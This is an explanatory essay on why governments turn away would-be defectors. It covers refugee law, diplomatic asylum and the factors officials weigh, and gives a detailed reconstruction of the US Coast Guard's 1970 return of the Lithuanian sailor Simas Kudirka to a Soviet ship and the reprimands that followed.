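# States turning away would-be defectors, from Simas Kudirka to Wang Lijun

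## What a state decides when a defector asks for protection

A defector is a person who leaves the control of their own government and offers themselves, or what they know, to another. The government they leave is the origin state, which usually wants them back. The government they approach is called the receiving state, even if it turns them away.

Defectors can bring codes, weapons designs or the names of spies, and their arrival is good publicity because someone who knew the rival system from inside chose to leave it. Governments therefore tend to promise them a welcome. *Asylum Denied* (Mann, 1972) begins with the long-standing US policy of granting asylum to deserving refugees and defectors, then describes how the US Coast Guard sent the Lithuanian sailor Simas Kudirka back to the Soviet ship he had jumped from in November 1970. In 2012 Wang Lijun, the police chief of the Chinese city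 of Chongqing, entered a US consulate and left it for Chinese custody. A government's legal obligations and what its officials have to weigh, often in a few hours, help explain why it would give such people up.

### The terms

Officials define "defector" differently. The U.S. State Department's *Walk-in Guidance for 2009* (2009), a secret cable to embassies that later leaked, defines a defector as someone who has escaped their home country's control and is of special interest to the US government. By that definition, a deckhand with no useful information is only an asylum seeker, so officials have already made part of the decision about protection when they call someone a defector.

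A walk-in, such as Wang, is a person who approaches a foreign embassy, ship or official uninvited to offer information or ask for protection. Not all walk-ins defect. A clerk who hands over documents and then returns to work, for example, has not left their government's control.

Asylum and temporary refuge are easy to confuse. Asylum is a legal status that lets a person stay in a state's territory because they would face persecution at home. Costa Rica gave it to Juan Carlos Arce, a human rights lawyer who fled Nicaragua on foot in 2018 and tells his story in ABC News' *6 refugees speak out as UN-backed treaty to help people fleeing war* (2026). Temporary refuge is short-term shelter in an embassy, consulate or ship for someone in immediate danger, with no promise of asylum. In an early example from the United Nations' *Question of Diplomatic Asylum* (1975), the USS *St. Louis* took Peru's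 vice-president on board in 1831, with the Peruvian government's agreement, only for as long as he needed to escape a mob.

Diplomatic asylum goes further than temporary refuge. The sheltering state claims a right to protect a person inside its embassy from the local authorities, and expects those authorities to let the person leave the country. Mexico sheltered Betssy Chávez, a former Peruvian prime minister, in its embassy in Lima until August 2026, when Peru gave her a safe-conduct (a guarantee of unhindered passage) and she flew out on a Mexican Air Force plane (Vargas, 2026, *Peru Mexico Relations Restored as Betssy Chávez Flies Out*). The practice survives mainly in Latin America. Colombia once told the International Court of Justice that this was because revolutions were unusually frequent there and often endangered the lives of the losing side. The United States and most other countries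 do not recognise diplomatic asylum.

Refugee law forbids states to return people to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened. This rule, called non-refoulement, barred Costa Rica from putting Arce on a bus back to Nicaragua.

Bona fides are the evidence that a defector is who they say they are and is not acting for the origin state. Embassy staff copy identity papers at the start of an interview, but these are only a small part of this evidence. A provocation is a false defection, staged by the origin state to deceive, expose or embarrass the receiving state. The State Department official whom the Coast Guard consulted about Kudirka thought the defection might be a provocation.

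### What refugee law forbids

Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, which appears in the UN refugee agency's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*, contains the rule of non-refoulement. No state may expel or return a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to territories where their life or freedom would be threatened because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A refugee cannot claim this protection if the state has reasonable grounds to regard them as a danger to its security, or if they have a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and endanger the community.

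Article 1F works earlier, by keeping some people out of the Convention altogether. It excludes anyone about whom there are "serious reasons for considering" that they have committed:

- a war crime, a crime against peace or a crime against humanity;
- a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge, before that country admitted them as a refugee;
- acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations.

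None of these grounds for exclusion requires a conviction. Treason is a plainly political crime, so a defector's disloyalty does not by itself trigger the exclusion for non-political crimes, but a robbery committed during the escape might. An origin state that wants someone back therefore has a reason to accuse them of an ordinary crime.

The law of refuge once tended to protect common criminals rather than people accused of political crimes. A Venetian statute of 1554 protected fugitives in a diplomat's house only if their offence was a common crime, and rulers regularly insisted on getting traitors back. In 1540 Venice had used threats to get several magistrates accused of treason out of the French embassy, and in 1609 England cited that precedent to recover a chaplain from the Venetian ambassador. In 1747 the British ambassador in Stockholm gave up Christopher Springer, a merchant the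 Swedes had convicted of complicity in treason. According to the United Nations report, legal writers agreed by the nineteenth century that ordinary criminals had no claim to shelter in an embassy and disagreed only about political offenders.

Neither article gives anyone the right to settle in the state whose protection they seek. Article 33 restricts where a state may send a refugee, but a state can comply by sending them to a third country where they are safe.

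The United States never joined the 1951 Convention, which originally covered only people fleeing events before that year. It instead joined the 1967 Protocol, a separate treaty that removed the date limit and bound its members to the Convention's main provisions. President Johnson sent the Protocol to the Senate on 1 August 1968, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United Nations' *Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1968) dates the US accession to 1 November of that year, with two reservations. These concerned only taxes and social security, so Article 33 applied in full when Kudirka jumped two years later.

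In 2001 the states that had joined these treaties declared that non-refoulement is also part of customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined them. Nearly 150 countries belong to the Convention, but ABC News reported on the Convention's 75th anniversary that some had denied entry to asylum seekers and that the United States was sending them to third countries.

### Where the person is standing

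The Convention defines a refugee as someone "outside the country of his nationality", so two people with the same story and the same fear can have quite different claims depending on where they are when they ask for protection.

Someone who has reached the receiving state's soil is in the best position, because they are already outside their own country, don't need to be smuggled out, and are protected by Article 33 if they meet the definition. Someone on a ship in the state's territorial waters is in a similar position. On the high seas, protection is disputed. In *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), which concerned Haitians whose boats the President had ordered the Coast Guard to turn back, Justice Stevens held for the US Supreme Court that Article 33 does not apply to the Coast Guard's actions there. In *Limiting the Damage* (2014), Frelick, then head of refugee rights at Human Rights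 Watch, endorsed UNHCR's description of the judgment as a "setback to modern international refugee law". Under that ruling, a sailor on a US cutter has a treaty claim a mile off Martha's Vineyard, where Kudirka made his attempt, but not in the middle of the Atlantic.

A person inside a foreign embassy in their own capital is in a much weaker position. They have not left their country, so they do not meet the Convention's definition of a refugee, however real the danger. The embassy's inviolability protects them, but only while they stay inside. The U.S. State Department's *Immunities of U.S. Representatives and Establishments Abroad* (2006) describes such premises as immune from entry and search. Early modern lawyers such as Grotius relied on a legal fiction that an ambassador was outside the country where he served. Several nineteenth-century writers rejected the fiction, or at least denied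 that it created any right of asylum.

Under US law, a person can apply for asylum only in the United States. People who ask a US embassy specifically for asylum will therefore probably be turned away, as The Washington Diplomat's *Refuge or Refusal* explains. Even a person sheltered by an embassy usually needs the origin state's consent to reach an airport. Peru let Betssy Chávez leave for Mexico although she had been sentenced to 11 years and 5 months for conspiracy to commit rebellion. According to Crónica Viva's *Betssy Chávez viajó a México* (2026), Peru's foreign minister said that he was complying with the Caracas Convention, a 1954 treaty on diplomatic asylum. Without such a treaty, an embassy can only try to persuade the origin state to let the person leave.

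A defector in a third country is outside their own country and so can qualify as a refugee, but the duty to protect them falls first on the local government. US embassies normally refer such people to that government or to UNHCR. Leaving is easy if the host government is friendly to the receiving state, but if it is friendlier to the origin state, it may deport the defector before the paperwork is finished.

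### What the receiving state weighs

The U.S. State Department told its embassies to balance several factors when a walk-in arrives, including the safety of the post, the safety of the individual, the person's intelligence value and bona fides, whether someone else could protect them, and how much time is available. Of these, refugee law is concerned with the individual's safety. Six other considerations concern the receiving state's own interests.

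1. The expected value of the person: what they know, what they can do, and what their choice is worth as propaganda. A good deal of this is available without admitting them. Embassy security officers try to find out early how much time a walk-in has and how to contact them again, and an interview may yield most of what there is. The value of admission is whatever the interview cannot capture.

2. The chance that they are false. The State Department warned that walk-ins may be mentally disturbed, or may be fabricators, sellers of intelligence, provocateurs from hostile services or scouts for terrorists. Demeanour is a poor guide, since genuine walk-ins are often nervous too, and the department had guards briefed accordingly. Mistakes are costly in both directions. A provocateur who gets in can plant false information, and a genuine source who is refused may not get a second chance.

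3. The cost to relations with the origin state. Peru broke off relations with Mexico when it learned that Chávez was in the embassy, according to El Universal's *Perú analiza salvoconducto para Betssy Chávez; México espera resolución sobre el asilo* (2026), and restored them when she left. The stakes can also be small and local: the admiral who decided on Kudirka's return was worried about talks on fishing.

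4. The danger to staff or the public. US guards must search walk-ins before letting them inside the security perimeter, and must refuse anyone carrying a suspicious object, even if that object is the proof of their story. Temporary refuge is out of the question if it would put the embassy's security in jeopardy. A person with a violent past raises the same worry for the population at large.

5. The chance of getting them out. This matters most in hostile countries, where shelter can make things worse. The longer a person stays, the likelier it is that the local government notices and retaliates, and the end may be a stalemate with the person living in the embassy indefinitely.

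6. The cost at home if a refusal becomes known. Embassies had to decline comment to the press on walk-in cases, unless instructed otherwise, and to consult Washington before answering Congress. Political sensitivity was also one of the grounds on which the department would consider bringing someone to the United States by special permission. A refusal that stays secret costs nothing at home. It also leaves no public record, so the known refusals are probably a skewed sample, heavy with cases that went badly enough to become a scandal.

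These estimates affect one another, so a state cannot simply add them up. Doubt about whether a defector is genuine lowers the person's expected value but not the diplomatic damage, since the origin state can protest just as loudly over a fake. Poor odds of getting someone out reduce the expected benefit of admission and increase the expected harm from trying. No one official has all the estimates, either. In a US embassy, the security officer does the first interview, the intelligence agencies take over if they want the person, the head of the mission or a stand-in decides on temporary refuge, and Washington decides on admission. With a mob or a police cordon outside, they may have to decide before anyone has checked any of the person's claims.

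### Between admission and return

A state can admit a defector without granting asylum. The United States usually brings defectors in on parole, a discretionary permission to enter on humanitarian or public-benefit grounds that does not require the person to qualify as a refugee first.

The mildest alternative is to hear the person out and let them go, perhaps with a way to make contact later. This preserves some of the intelligence value and avoids most of the diplomatic damage, but the walk-in still bears the risk. A state can also pass the person on to the host government, to UNHCR or to a third country willing to settle them. Where the host was hostile and transport impossible, US officials could tell a walk-in that the United States would consider admitting them if they reached "a more friendly country", and then try to have someone waiting at the first transit point. The defector would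 still have to make the dangerous part of the journey on their own.

An embassy can also shelter someone in secret, but once the local authorities find out, it has to negotiate with them for the person's safe-conduct. Before granting discretionary refuge, US officials were to ask whether the person could leave unnoticed, and whether the visit could be explained without putting the person in more danger.

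A state can hand a sailor back to their ship or send a citizen out of its embassy in their own capital. The second is legally different from a return because the person never left their country, but in both cases they may be arrested within minutes. The U.S. State Department required embassy managers to make reasonably sure that anyone leaving temporary refuge did so voluntarily, which is hard to establish when the alternative is to stay in a building surrounded by police.

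## The return of Simas Kudirka, 23 November 1970

Simas Kudirka spent more than seven hours on an American ship in American waters before the US Coast Guard let Soviet sailors tie him up and take him away. Three hours before Kudirka jumped, a rear admiral on sick leave had decided by telephone to give him back. The officials in Washington who could have reversed that decision believed the matter was closed while he was still aboard.

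Mann, a colonel in the US Marines, reconstructed the day from the Coast Guard's and the State Department's own investigations, hearings in the House of Representatives, and interviews with some of the cutter's officers. He gives a time for nearly every call and message, so readers can work out what each official knew when he made his decision.

### The talks and the first warning

The fishermen of New Bedford, Massachusetts, thought the Soviet fleet off New England was taking too many yellowtail flounder. The Soviets denied it, and the two sides agreed to meet at sea, as Americans and Soviet fleets had done off both coasts in recent years. The Coast Guard cutter *Vigilant*, 210 feet long with a crew of 71, carried the American delegation out. At 10:30 am, about a mile off Martha's Vineyard, it tied up beside the anchored *Sovietskaya Litva*, a factory ship more than twice its length. The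 cutter's captain, Commander Ralph Eustis, crossed over with the delegation for lunch, cognac and talks.

The crews chatted across the rails and swapped cigarettes and sweets. When some of the Americans jokingly invited the Soviet sailors over, the sailors drew their fingers across their necks. At about 11 am Kudirka caught the attention of Lieutenant Douglas Lundberg, the cutter's operations officer, who was standing some eight feet away. Kudirka looked over each shoulder and said "gestapo, gestapo", and Lundberg got the impression that he wanted to defect. A little later Kudirka told Lieutenant Commander Paul Pakos, the cutter's second-in-command, that the water was not too cold.

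Kudirka had decided to defect only that morning, according to Emerging Europe's *Jump for freedom*. He had seen two shipmates pocket American magazines that the cutter's crew had tossed across, and then heard the ship's political officers say that the two would never go to sea again. His career had gone badly since 1948, when he refused to turn in a cousin who was fighting the Soviets. He was a radio technician, but he mostly cleaned toilets, and he never received the papers he needed to go ashore in a foreign port. He had a wife and two children in Lithuania and hoped to bring them over within a couple of years.

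Pakos took him seriously. At 12:43 pm he radioed the First Coast Guard District in Boston that there was an 80 per cent chance that a crewman would try to defect, that nobody had enticed the man, and that he meant to swim. Pakos proposed that if the escape went unnoticed, he would call the delegation back on some pretext and leave. He expected serious trouble if the Soviets noticed while the delegation was still on their ship, and he asked for advice.

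### Ten minutes in Boston

Captain Fletcher Brown was running the Boston district because its commander, Rear Admiral William Ellis, had been on sick leave since 3 November. Brown was at lunch when the message arrived and read it shortly after 1:07. He showed it to his legal officer, Commander Jerome Flanagan, who told him that if the man defected, the Coast Guard should turn him over to the State Department or the Immigration Service. Brown then telephoned Coast Guard headquarters in Washington and, at 1:20, called Ellis at home.

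Ellis had three worries. The Soviet ship had entered US waters by invitation, a defection could disrupt talks that mattered to the fishing industry, and Americans were still aboard the ship. He told Brown, "If we get the defector, we should give him back." By 1:30 Brown was telling a staff officer that they would return the man. They had deliberated for ten minutes, and neither officer knew the man's name, job or reasons for wanting to leave.

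Brown's reply to the cutter dealt with only part of this. He told the crew to take no overt action, to get Eustis back aboard, and, if the man went into the water, to give the Soviets every opportunity to recover him. He did not say what to do if the man reached the *Vigilant*, so the cutter's officers spent the afternoon unaware that Boston had already decided. Eustis had heard of other defections and assumed that Kudirka would get asylum.

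Brown seems to have had doubts. He called three of his officers together, and they agreed that any final decision to return the man should rest on guidance from the Commandant of the Coast Guard, the State Department or both. Flanagan repeated that they should keep the man aboard, bring him to Boston and hand him over there. At about 3:30 Brown phoned Ellis and passed this on. Ellis answered that he had heard no new facts and had no reason to change his mind.

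At about 2 pm Kudirka threw Lundberg a packet of Soviet cigarettes. Lundberg felt a bulge in it, thanked him, and smoked one on the bridge to avoid arousing suspicion. He then went inside, tore the packet open, and found a note two inches square. Kudirka had written in broken English that he would come across after the conference, once the American delegates had returned to their ship, and he asked for a signal. The officers gave none, because Pakos had ordered them not to encourage him. Pakos called Eustis back, using some old rescue messages as a pretext, and at 2:23 Eustis reported that Kudirka planned to escape when the *Vigilant* was ready to depart. The report was delayed in the Coast Guard's radio system, and Boston did not receive it until 6:38.

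Ellis was worried, among other things, about the Americans on the Soviet ship, and Kudirka was proposing to wait until they had left it. Prompt delivery of this proposal would have weakened the case for returning him while there was still time to think. But it might not have changed the outcome, because Ellis held to his decision even after he learned at 5:15 that Kudirka was aboard and the cutter was ready to leave.

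### What Washington was asked

Rear Admiral Robert Hammond, the chief of operations at Coast Guard headquarters, took Brown's first call at about 1:18. The two men decided that the main difficulty was how forcefully the cutter's crew could compete with the Soviets to pull a man out of the sea. This was a natural reading of Pakos's message, but they did not discuss what to do with the man if he turned up on deck. Hammond told his intelligence chief, Captain Wallace Dahlgren, to ask the State Department about getting the defector out of the water, but did not tell him to ask about US policy on defectors.

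Dahlgren did not reach the right person until 2:45. This was Edward Killham, who handled bilateral affairs on the department's Soviet desk. Killham asked to read the cutter's message first and called back at 3:15. He advised that the Coast Guard should not entice the man, but could carry out its usual search and rescue if he was in the water. He worried that the defection might be a provocation, and about what would happen if the man got aboard the cutter while there were Americans on the Soviet ship. He would give no advice on that situation until it happened, and he asked the Coast Guard to notify the department if it did. Mann found no sign that anyone had told Killham the ships were in US territorial waters.

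Killham never told Dahlgren to keep Kudirka in the meantime. He later explained that he could not imagine anyone returning a defector without first asking the State Department. But Ellis had decided almost two hours earlier to return Kudirka, and Brown had not told headquarters.

In *Edward L. Killham*, an oral history recorded in 1992, Killham (1998) was still angry about it. He remembered telling the Coast Guard that it ought to be able to beat the Russians to a man in the water, and complained that Boston had ordered the cutter to do the opposite. The order cannot have defied his advice, because Brown drafted it more than an hour before Killham first spoke to Dahlgren. His complaint is fairer about what came next, since Brown had the advice by 3:45, but Mann records no correction to the cutter, and at 5:15 Ellis again told Eustis to let the Soviets go first.

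Killham is not a neutral witness, since Lithuanian-Americans had paraded outside the State Department demanding his dismissal. His memory also sometimes mixes what he knew at the time with what he learned later. For example, he recalled the Coast Guard telling him about the cryptic note that afternoon, but Eustis's report of it had not yet reached Boston.

At 4:12, as the working day was ending, Brown asked Hammond whether he should catch his usual transport home, and Hammond saw no reason not to. Brown left at 4:30, ten minutes after Kudirka had boarded the *Vigilant*, without putting anyone in charge of the case. In Washington, Killham briefed Edward Mainland, a colleague who had the evening duty for the Soviet desk, but neither told the State Department's Operations Center, which would take any call from the Coast Guard that night.

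### The jump and the first calls

The talks had ended shortly before 4 pm, after farewell toasts. The cutter could not leave at once because the Soviet fleet commander wanted to see it, and Eustis felt obliged to invite about a dozen Soviet officers aboard. It was getting dark when Kudirka, back at the rail of his own ship, looked down at the cutter's forward deck as if to ask whether it would be a good place to land, then stared at Pakos, who shrugged. A few minutes later, at about 4:20, Kudirka appeared on the *Vigilant*'s bridge, embraced Pakos and called him "comrade". Pakos hid him in a small toilet used by the crewmen on watch.

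Accounts differ on whether anyone saw him arrive. Emerging Europe reports that he ran straight into Ivan Burkal, the Soviet fleet commander, before he reached the bridge. Eustis told Brown that evening that he believed Kudirka had come across with the invited guests. In Mann's account, Kudirka jumped to a lower deck, and three Soviet officers on the flight deck showed no alarm afterwards. If Burkal did meet him, Pakos's plan to slip away unnoticed could never have worked. Either way, the Soviets knew by about 5:45, when they told the American interpreter, Alexis Obolensky, that one of their crew was aboard.

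Lituanus' *Statement and transcriptions of conversations by Coast Guard officers* (1972) reprints transcripts of the radio calls from the House hearings. Eustis could not reach Brown, who was on his way home, so at 5:15 he spoke to Ellis. He reported that a man had defected, that he believed the Soviets knew, and that the *Vigilant* was "all ready to get away". Ellis replied that the Soviets ought to be told, and that Eustis could keep the man if they did nothing but should otherwise put him back. He gave as his reason "the interest of not fouling up any of our arrangements" on fishing. He did not ask whether any Americans were still on the Soviet ship.

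Eustis talked with Kudirka for more than half an hour and came away convinced that he was sincere. This conversation was the only real test of Kudirka's sincerity that day. Killham was the only official who raised the fear of a provocation, which was reasonable in 1970, but he never heard that Kudirka was aboard and could be questioned.

At about 6:15 Brown, now at home, got through to the cutter. Eustis told him that Kudirka feared for his life and would go over the side whatever the Coast Guard did. Eustis proposed sending the Soviet officers back to their ship and standing by with Kudirka aboard. He thought the officers would leave if told to, though they would be "very unhappy about it", and he reminded Brown that the ships were inside US waters, where the Americans had full jurisdiction. Brown said the State Department would have to resolve it. He told Eustis to stay where he was and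 ask the Soviets to leave.

For a short time on Monday evening, the Coast Guard intended to keep Kudirka and consult Washington, as Flanagan had advised at lunchtime. Brown had told his duty officer that it might be best to take Kudirka to New Bedford. But he asked the officer to wait before calling headquarters and rang Admiral Ellis first. He did not tell Ellis that headquarters wanted news of any developments. Ellis said that the cutter should not return Kudirka unasked, but should return him if the Soviets requested it. At 6:45 Brown called the *Vigilant* again with those instructions.

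Admiral Ellis had no formal command that night. Brown, the acting commander, could have ignored his advice, but he had been treating it as an order all day.

### A request for a request

The Soviets had still not asked for Kudirka. Four of them, including Burkal, had been sitting in Eustis's cabin since about 5:20 without making conversation. Brown now ordered Eustis to get a definite answer from the master of the Soviet ship. He repeated several times over a bad radio link that Kudirka could go back only if the master specifically requested it. Brown may have meant this as a safeguard, but Eustis took it as a formality, and at 7:20 he told the Boston duty officer he would make sure the master requested Kudirka's return.

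TIME's *Refugees*, written within weeks of the incident, says that Eustis deliberately misunderstood his orders during these calls to save Kudirka. The transcripts only weakly support this. TIME presents Ellis's instructions about a man in the water as an answer to Eustis's plea for the defector, but Ellis spoke at 5:15 and Eustis made that plea to Brown about an hour later. Eustis did keep raising the idea that he might pick Kudirka up from the sea, and Brown did tell him that he had misinterpreted an order. But Brown could hardly hear him, aircraft interrupted one call, and both men constantly asked each other to repeat themselves. Eustis was clearly looking for a way to avoid the order, but it is harder to show that he pretended not to understand it.

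He also argued to Brown that Kudirka's life would probably be in danger if he went back, and Brown relayed this to Ellis at 7:30. Ellis replied, "They are not barbarians," and took no further part that night. The following May, a Soviet court tried Kudirka for treason (A Chronicle of Current Events, *The Trial of Simas Kudirka, May 1971*, 1971) and sentenced him to ten years' forced labour (Shub, *Report on the Trial Testimony of Simas Kudirka*, 1972).

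At 8 pm the Soviets produced the letter that Brown had asked for. The *Sovietskaya Litva*'s captain, Vladimir Popov, alleged that the radio operator Kudirka had broken into his cabin, forced the safe, stolen 3,000 rubles and hidden on the American ship. Popov asked the Americans to search for Kudirka and return him. According to Mann, the Soviets often made false accusations of ordinary crime to stop other countries from granting asylum. Kudirka later emptied his pockets in front of Eustis, and there were no rubles in them.

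Nobody investigated the accusation of theft, and Eustis didn't need it to get approval. When he reported to Brown at about 8:20, he said that he had a formal written request and did not mention the accusation. Brown told him to go ahead.

Just before that call, three people aboard the cutter had tried to stop the return. William Gordon, who represented the federal fisheries service at the talks, tried to telephone an acquaintance at the State Department but could not reach him. He and Obolensky then urged Eustis to take Kudirka to the mainland and make the Soviets ask for him through diplomatic channels. Lieutenant Leo Morehouse, an observer from Coast Guard headquarters, advised contacting the State Department. Eustis continued to follow his instructions.

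### How the case closed in Washington

At 8:24 the Boston duty officer finally called Coast Guard headquarters. He reported that the defector had got aboard and asked to stay, but that the Soviet master had requested his return and that the man was going back in the custody of Soviet officers. Lieutenant Wayne Tritbough, the duty officer in Washington, relayed this by telephone to Hammond, the Commandant and two other senior officers. Hammond concluded that the return was over or nearly so and that Kudirka had gone willingly, although the caller had said that he did not want to go.

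Tritbough telephoned the State Department at 8:45. He later insisted that he had said the defector "is being returned" and had not suggested that the matter was over. Kevin McGuire, who took the call, said that Tritbough had told him the case was resolved and had approved a summary McGuire read back to him. Tritbough could not remember any summary. Both offices had tape recorders, but neither was running.

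It may be impossible to say which of them was right, and the dispute matters less here than it did to the two men's careers. Even on Tritbough's version, the return was still in progress and somebody could have stopped it, and the State Department had asked for news of Kudirka so that it could advise. McGuire told Mainland, who grew uneasy and rang the Coast Guard at 11:30 pm, waking Tritbough, who had heard nothing new. Neither called the ship. At that moment Kudirka was lying on the *Vigilant* tied up in a blanket, and Pakos was asking Brown for permission to use one of the cutter's boats to take him back.

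The State Department's spokesman said afterwards that things would have gone differently if the department had known that a defection had actually happened. That is probably true of the hours before 8:45, but after that the department knew at least enough to ask where Kudirka was.

### "No discretion"

Three hours passed between the message that closed the case in Washington and the return, because Kudirka refused to go and nobody wanted to force him. Eustis first tried to persuade him and got him as far as the captain's cabin, where Kudirka saw Burkal, cried "no, no" and ran. Burkal then tried and also failed. At 9:30 the Soviets asked Eustis to have his crew carry Kudirka across. Eustis refused, so they asked to telephone their embassy in Washington. A radioman opened the line for about five minutes, but nobody spoke on it, because Eustis did not want the Soviets calling their embassy before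 the Coast Guard and the State Department knew about it.

Pakos had meanwhile drafted a message to Boston, with a copy to the Commandant, recommending that the *Vigilant* leave with Kudirka aboard and let the State Department decide. Eustis did not send it because he felt that copying the Commandant would break the chain of command, and he assumed that headquarters already knew everything. Instead, he wrote down the main points and telephoned Brown at 10:14.

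Eustis told Brown that the situation was tense and that returning Kudirka would take force. He could not later remember whether he had recommended keeping him before Brown cut in, "You have no discretion. Use whatever force is necessary." Brown also told him not to let an incident occur. Eustis took this as a direct order, went back to his cabin and told the Soviets, "He's all yours."

The Soviets wanted to send six men and Eustis agreed to three, but five came across, bringing a blanket, some rope and a ball of cloth to gag Kudirka. Eustis said he let foreign sailors take Kudirka back because he thought pictures of Coast Guardsmen dragging a defector would look terrible. He also feared that people would accuse his crew of letting Kudirka escape if he went overboard and drowned, and he worried about the crew's morale. Kudirka asked for a knife to kill himself. When Eustis refused, Kudirka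 took off his shirt and gave Eustis his papers and books.

On the way down Kudirka broke free and tried to get into the cabin where the American civilians were sitting. Robert Brieze, the head of the New Bedford seafood producers and a refugee from Latvia, tried to push the Soviets off Kudirka until Gordon told him there were orders. Kudirka broke away again and went over the side of the boat deck. The Americans thought he had fallen between the ships, which were about three feet apart, and Eustis ordered the cutter to cast off. The crew cut the last two lines with axes.

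Kudirka had in fact swung down to the deck below. He was still on an American ship, which was under way and clear of the Soviet vessel, with only a small party of Soviets aboard. Eustis could have sailed for New Bedford, but he said he had a direct order. When Kudirka tried to climb over the stern rail, two Coast Guardsmen grabbed him to keep him from going overboard, and the Soviets took him from them.

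Witnesses agree that the Soviets then beat Kudirka. One struck his head repeatedly against a steel handrail, and others tied a line around his neck. Ensign John Hughes stopped them several times by talking to a Soviet mate who knew some English, but they started again whenever he left. Accounts differ about how badly they hurt Kudirka. Brieze told Congress that he saw blood on Kudirka's face, while the officers and crewmen whom Mann interviewed the following February had seen none. TIME describes him as unconscious in the boat, but the boat's crew told investigators they did not know whether he was conscious. Richard Maresca, who steered it, said in a statement reprinted by Lituanus that one man sat on Kudirka's head and punched him for the entire ride. The boat was back at the *Vigilant* by 11:55 pm.

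### Do Ellis's reasons stand up?

The safety of the Americans was a sound reason at 1:20 pm, when the American delegation was aboard the Soviet ship with its crew of about 185, but it no longer applied by evening. Gordon and Obolensky were in Eustis's cabin by 5:20, and Brieze was aboard the *Vigilant* too. In the recorded calls, Eustis never mentions an American left on the Soviet ship. Four or five Soviet officers, including their fleet commander, were now on the *Vigilant*. Some risk of a scuffle remained while the two vessels lay side by side, but that was a reason to send the officers back to their ship and leave, as Eustis had proposed.

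The effect on the talks is harder to judge, because Ellis was thinking about future ones. He told the Coast Guard's investigators that if the *Vigilant* became a haven, the Americans would never again have meaningful meetings with the Soviets, according to Emerging Europe. He had some grounds for this, since the meetings depended on goodwill and a captain who lost a sailor at one would probably not want to attend another. But the people who knew the talks best did not share his view. Gordon, the fisheries official, wanted to keep Kudirka. At about 7 pm, Eustis offered to put Gordon on the line to give his opinion, but Brown replied that the fisheries agent had no responsibility in the matter. Brieze, whose members had made the complaints about the flounder, tried to fight the Soviets off with his hands.

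The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also thought the Americans had miscalculated. RealClearWorld's *Human Rights and Détente* (2018) quotes a memorandum by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, about a December 1970 meeting. Dobrynin told Nixon that if the United States had granted asylum, he would have had to protest, and the matter "would have been forgotten within 24 hours". Dobrynin risked nothing by saying this once he had the sailor back, and embarrassing the Americans was part of his job. But his remark fits how the Soviets behaved that night. They waited for hours before asking for Kudirka, did so only after Eustis pressed them, and wanted to consult their embassy before using force.

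Ellis's remaining reason was that the Soviet ship had come by invitation. This was a matter of courtesy to guests, with no obvious bearing on a crewman who wanted to leave. Ellis may not have seen Kudirka as a political case. He later told Algis Rukšėnas, who wrote a book about the incident, "He's a deserter no matter what he is." Killham also thought that Ellis came from an old school of Coast Guard officers who returned a runaway sailor to his captain with no questions asked. Both remarks date from well after the event, but they would explain why nothing Brown passed on about Kudirka's sincerity and fear made any difference to Ellis. On this view, a deserter still belonged to his ship, however sincere or afraid he was.

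RealClearWorld also suggests that someone above the Coast Guard may have wanted Kudirka sent back to protect arms control talks with Moscow. An official in the Transportation Department, which then ran the Coast Guard, supposedly said Kissinger had wanted it. The article concedes that this is conjecture, and the order of events counts heavily against it. Ellis made his decision at 1:20, before the State Department's Soviet desk first heard of the case at 2:45, so a secret instruction could only have confirmed it. Mann's log of Brown's calls also shows that Ellis was guiding Brown that evening.

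### The radio operator nobody questioned

Eustis told Boston twice in the early evening that the defector was the Soviet ship's communications officer, and Popov called him a radio operator in the letter. Radio operators handle a ship's messages and sometimes its codes, so intelligence services have usually been interested in them. The *Sovietskaya Litva* was a mother ship for other Soviet vessels and had the commanders of four fishing fleets aboard that day. The Americans thought some of the Soviets at the talks looked like political or military officials.

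Neither Brown nor Ellis followed this up. Nobody in the recorded calls asked what Kudirka might know or remarked on the word "communications", which came up between questions about how many Soviets were aboard and who had invited them. The intelligence agencies appear to have had no part in it either. The CIA's *Journal*, a log kept by its congressional liaison office, notes that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had assured a House committee aide that it had no information about the case.

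Kudirka may not have known much. He was a technician on a fishing ship, out of favour with his superiors and often set to cleaning toilets, so they probably had not trusted him with anything sensitive. But Ellis weighed the fishing talks against a man he knew almost nothing about. Nobody had assessed Kudirka's intelligence value, so the refusal was not a decision that fishing rights mattered more than intelligence. If someone in Boston had asked what a Soviet radio operator might know, the question would probably have gone to people in Washington who dealt with defectors. Killham, for one, could not imagine sending such a man back without asking first.

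## Inquiries, new rules and the return of Miroslav Medvid in 1985

Dobrynin told Nixon that a Soviet protest over Kudirka would have passed within a day, but American anger over his return lasted much longer. William Rogers, the secretary of state, reportedly called it unbelievable that a Coast Guard commander had let Soviet crewmen board his ship and carry a man off. People protested in New York, Boston, Philadelphia, Cleveland and Chicago, according to Mann. TIME introduced Mader's *How Simas Was Returned* by saying that no event in recent memory had angered both the President and the public more. The Coast Guard and the State Department each investigated, and a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings and published a report in 1971.

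### The officers and the sailor

The Coast Guard's board of investigation wanted to court-martial Captain Brown for dereliction of duty. For Admiral Ellis, who had no formal command that night, it recommended only a reprimand and early retirement. The Commandant thought this was too lenient. Ellis had given "advice having the force of orders", and had stuck to it although he knew the senior staff disagreed and Brown had asked headquarters for guidance. On 18 December 1970 the Commandant therefore made both men choose between retiring at once with a punitive reprimand and facing a court-martial. Three days later Transportation Secretary John Volpe ruled out any court-martial, on the grounds that public criticism had already punished the two officers and their families. Both accepted reprimands and retired on 31 January 1971.

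Commander Eustis got a milder reprimand and a job ashore. The board blamed him for failing to restrain the Soviet sailors, but the Commandant thought he should never have let foreigners exercise authority over anyone aboard an American vessel, whether or not they were restrained. Eustis had used Soviet sailors to spare his own crew, and he lost his ship because of that decision. The Commandant also conceded that headquarters might well have insisted on clearer guidance from the State Department, but all three penalties that Mann records went to officers in the field.

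In early 1971, Mann repeated a press report that Kudirka was free and living in a new apartment. When Lituanus reprinted the article, its editors added that this was false and that Kudirka had been in solitary confinement until his trial. The claim that the Soviets sent Popov, the captain of the *Sovietskaya Litva*, to a labour camp for failing to prevent the escape comes from the same press report, so it is doubtful too.

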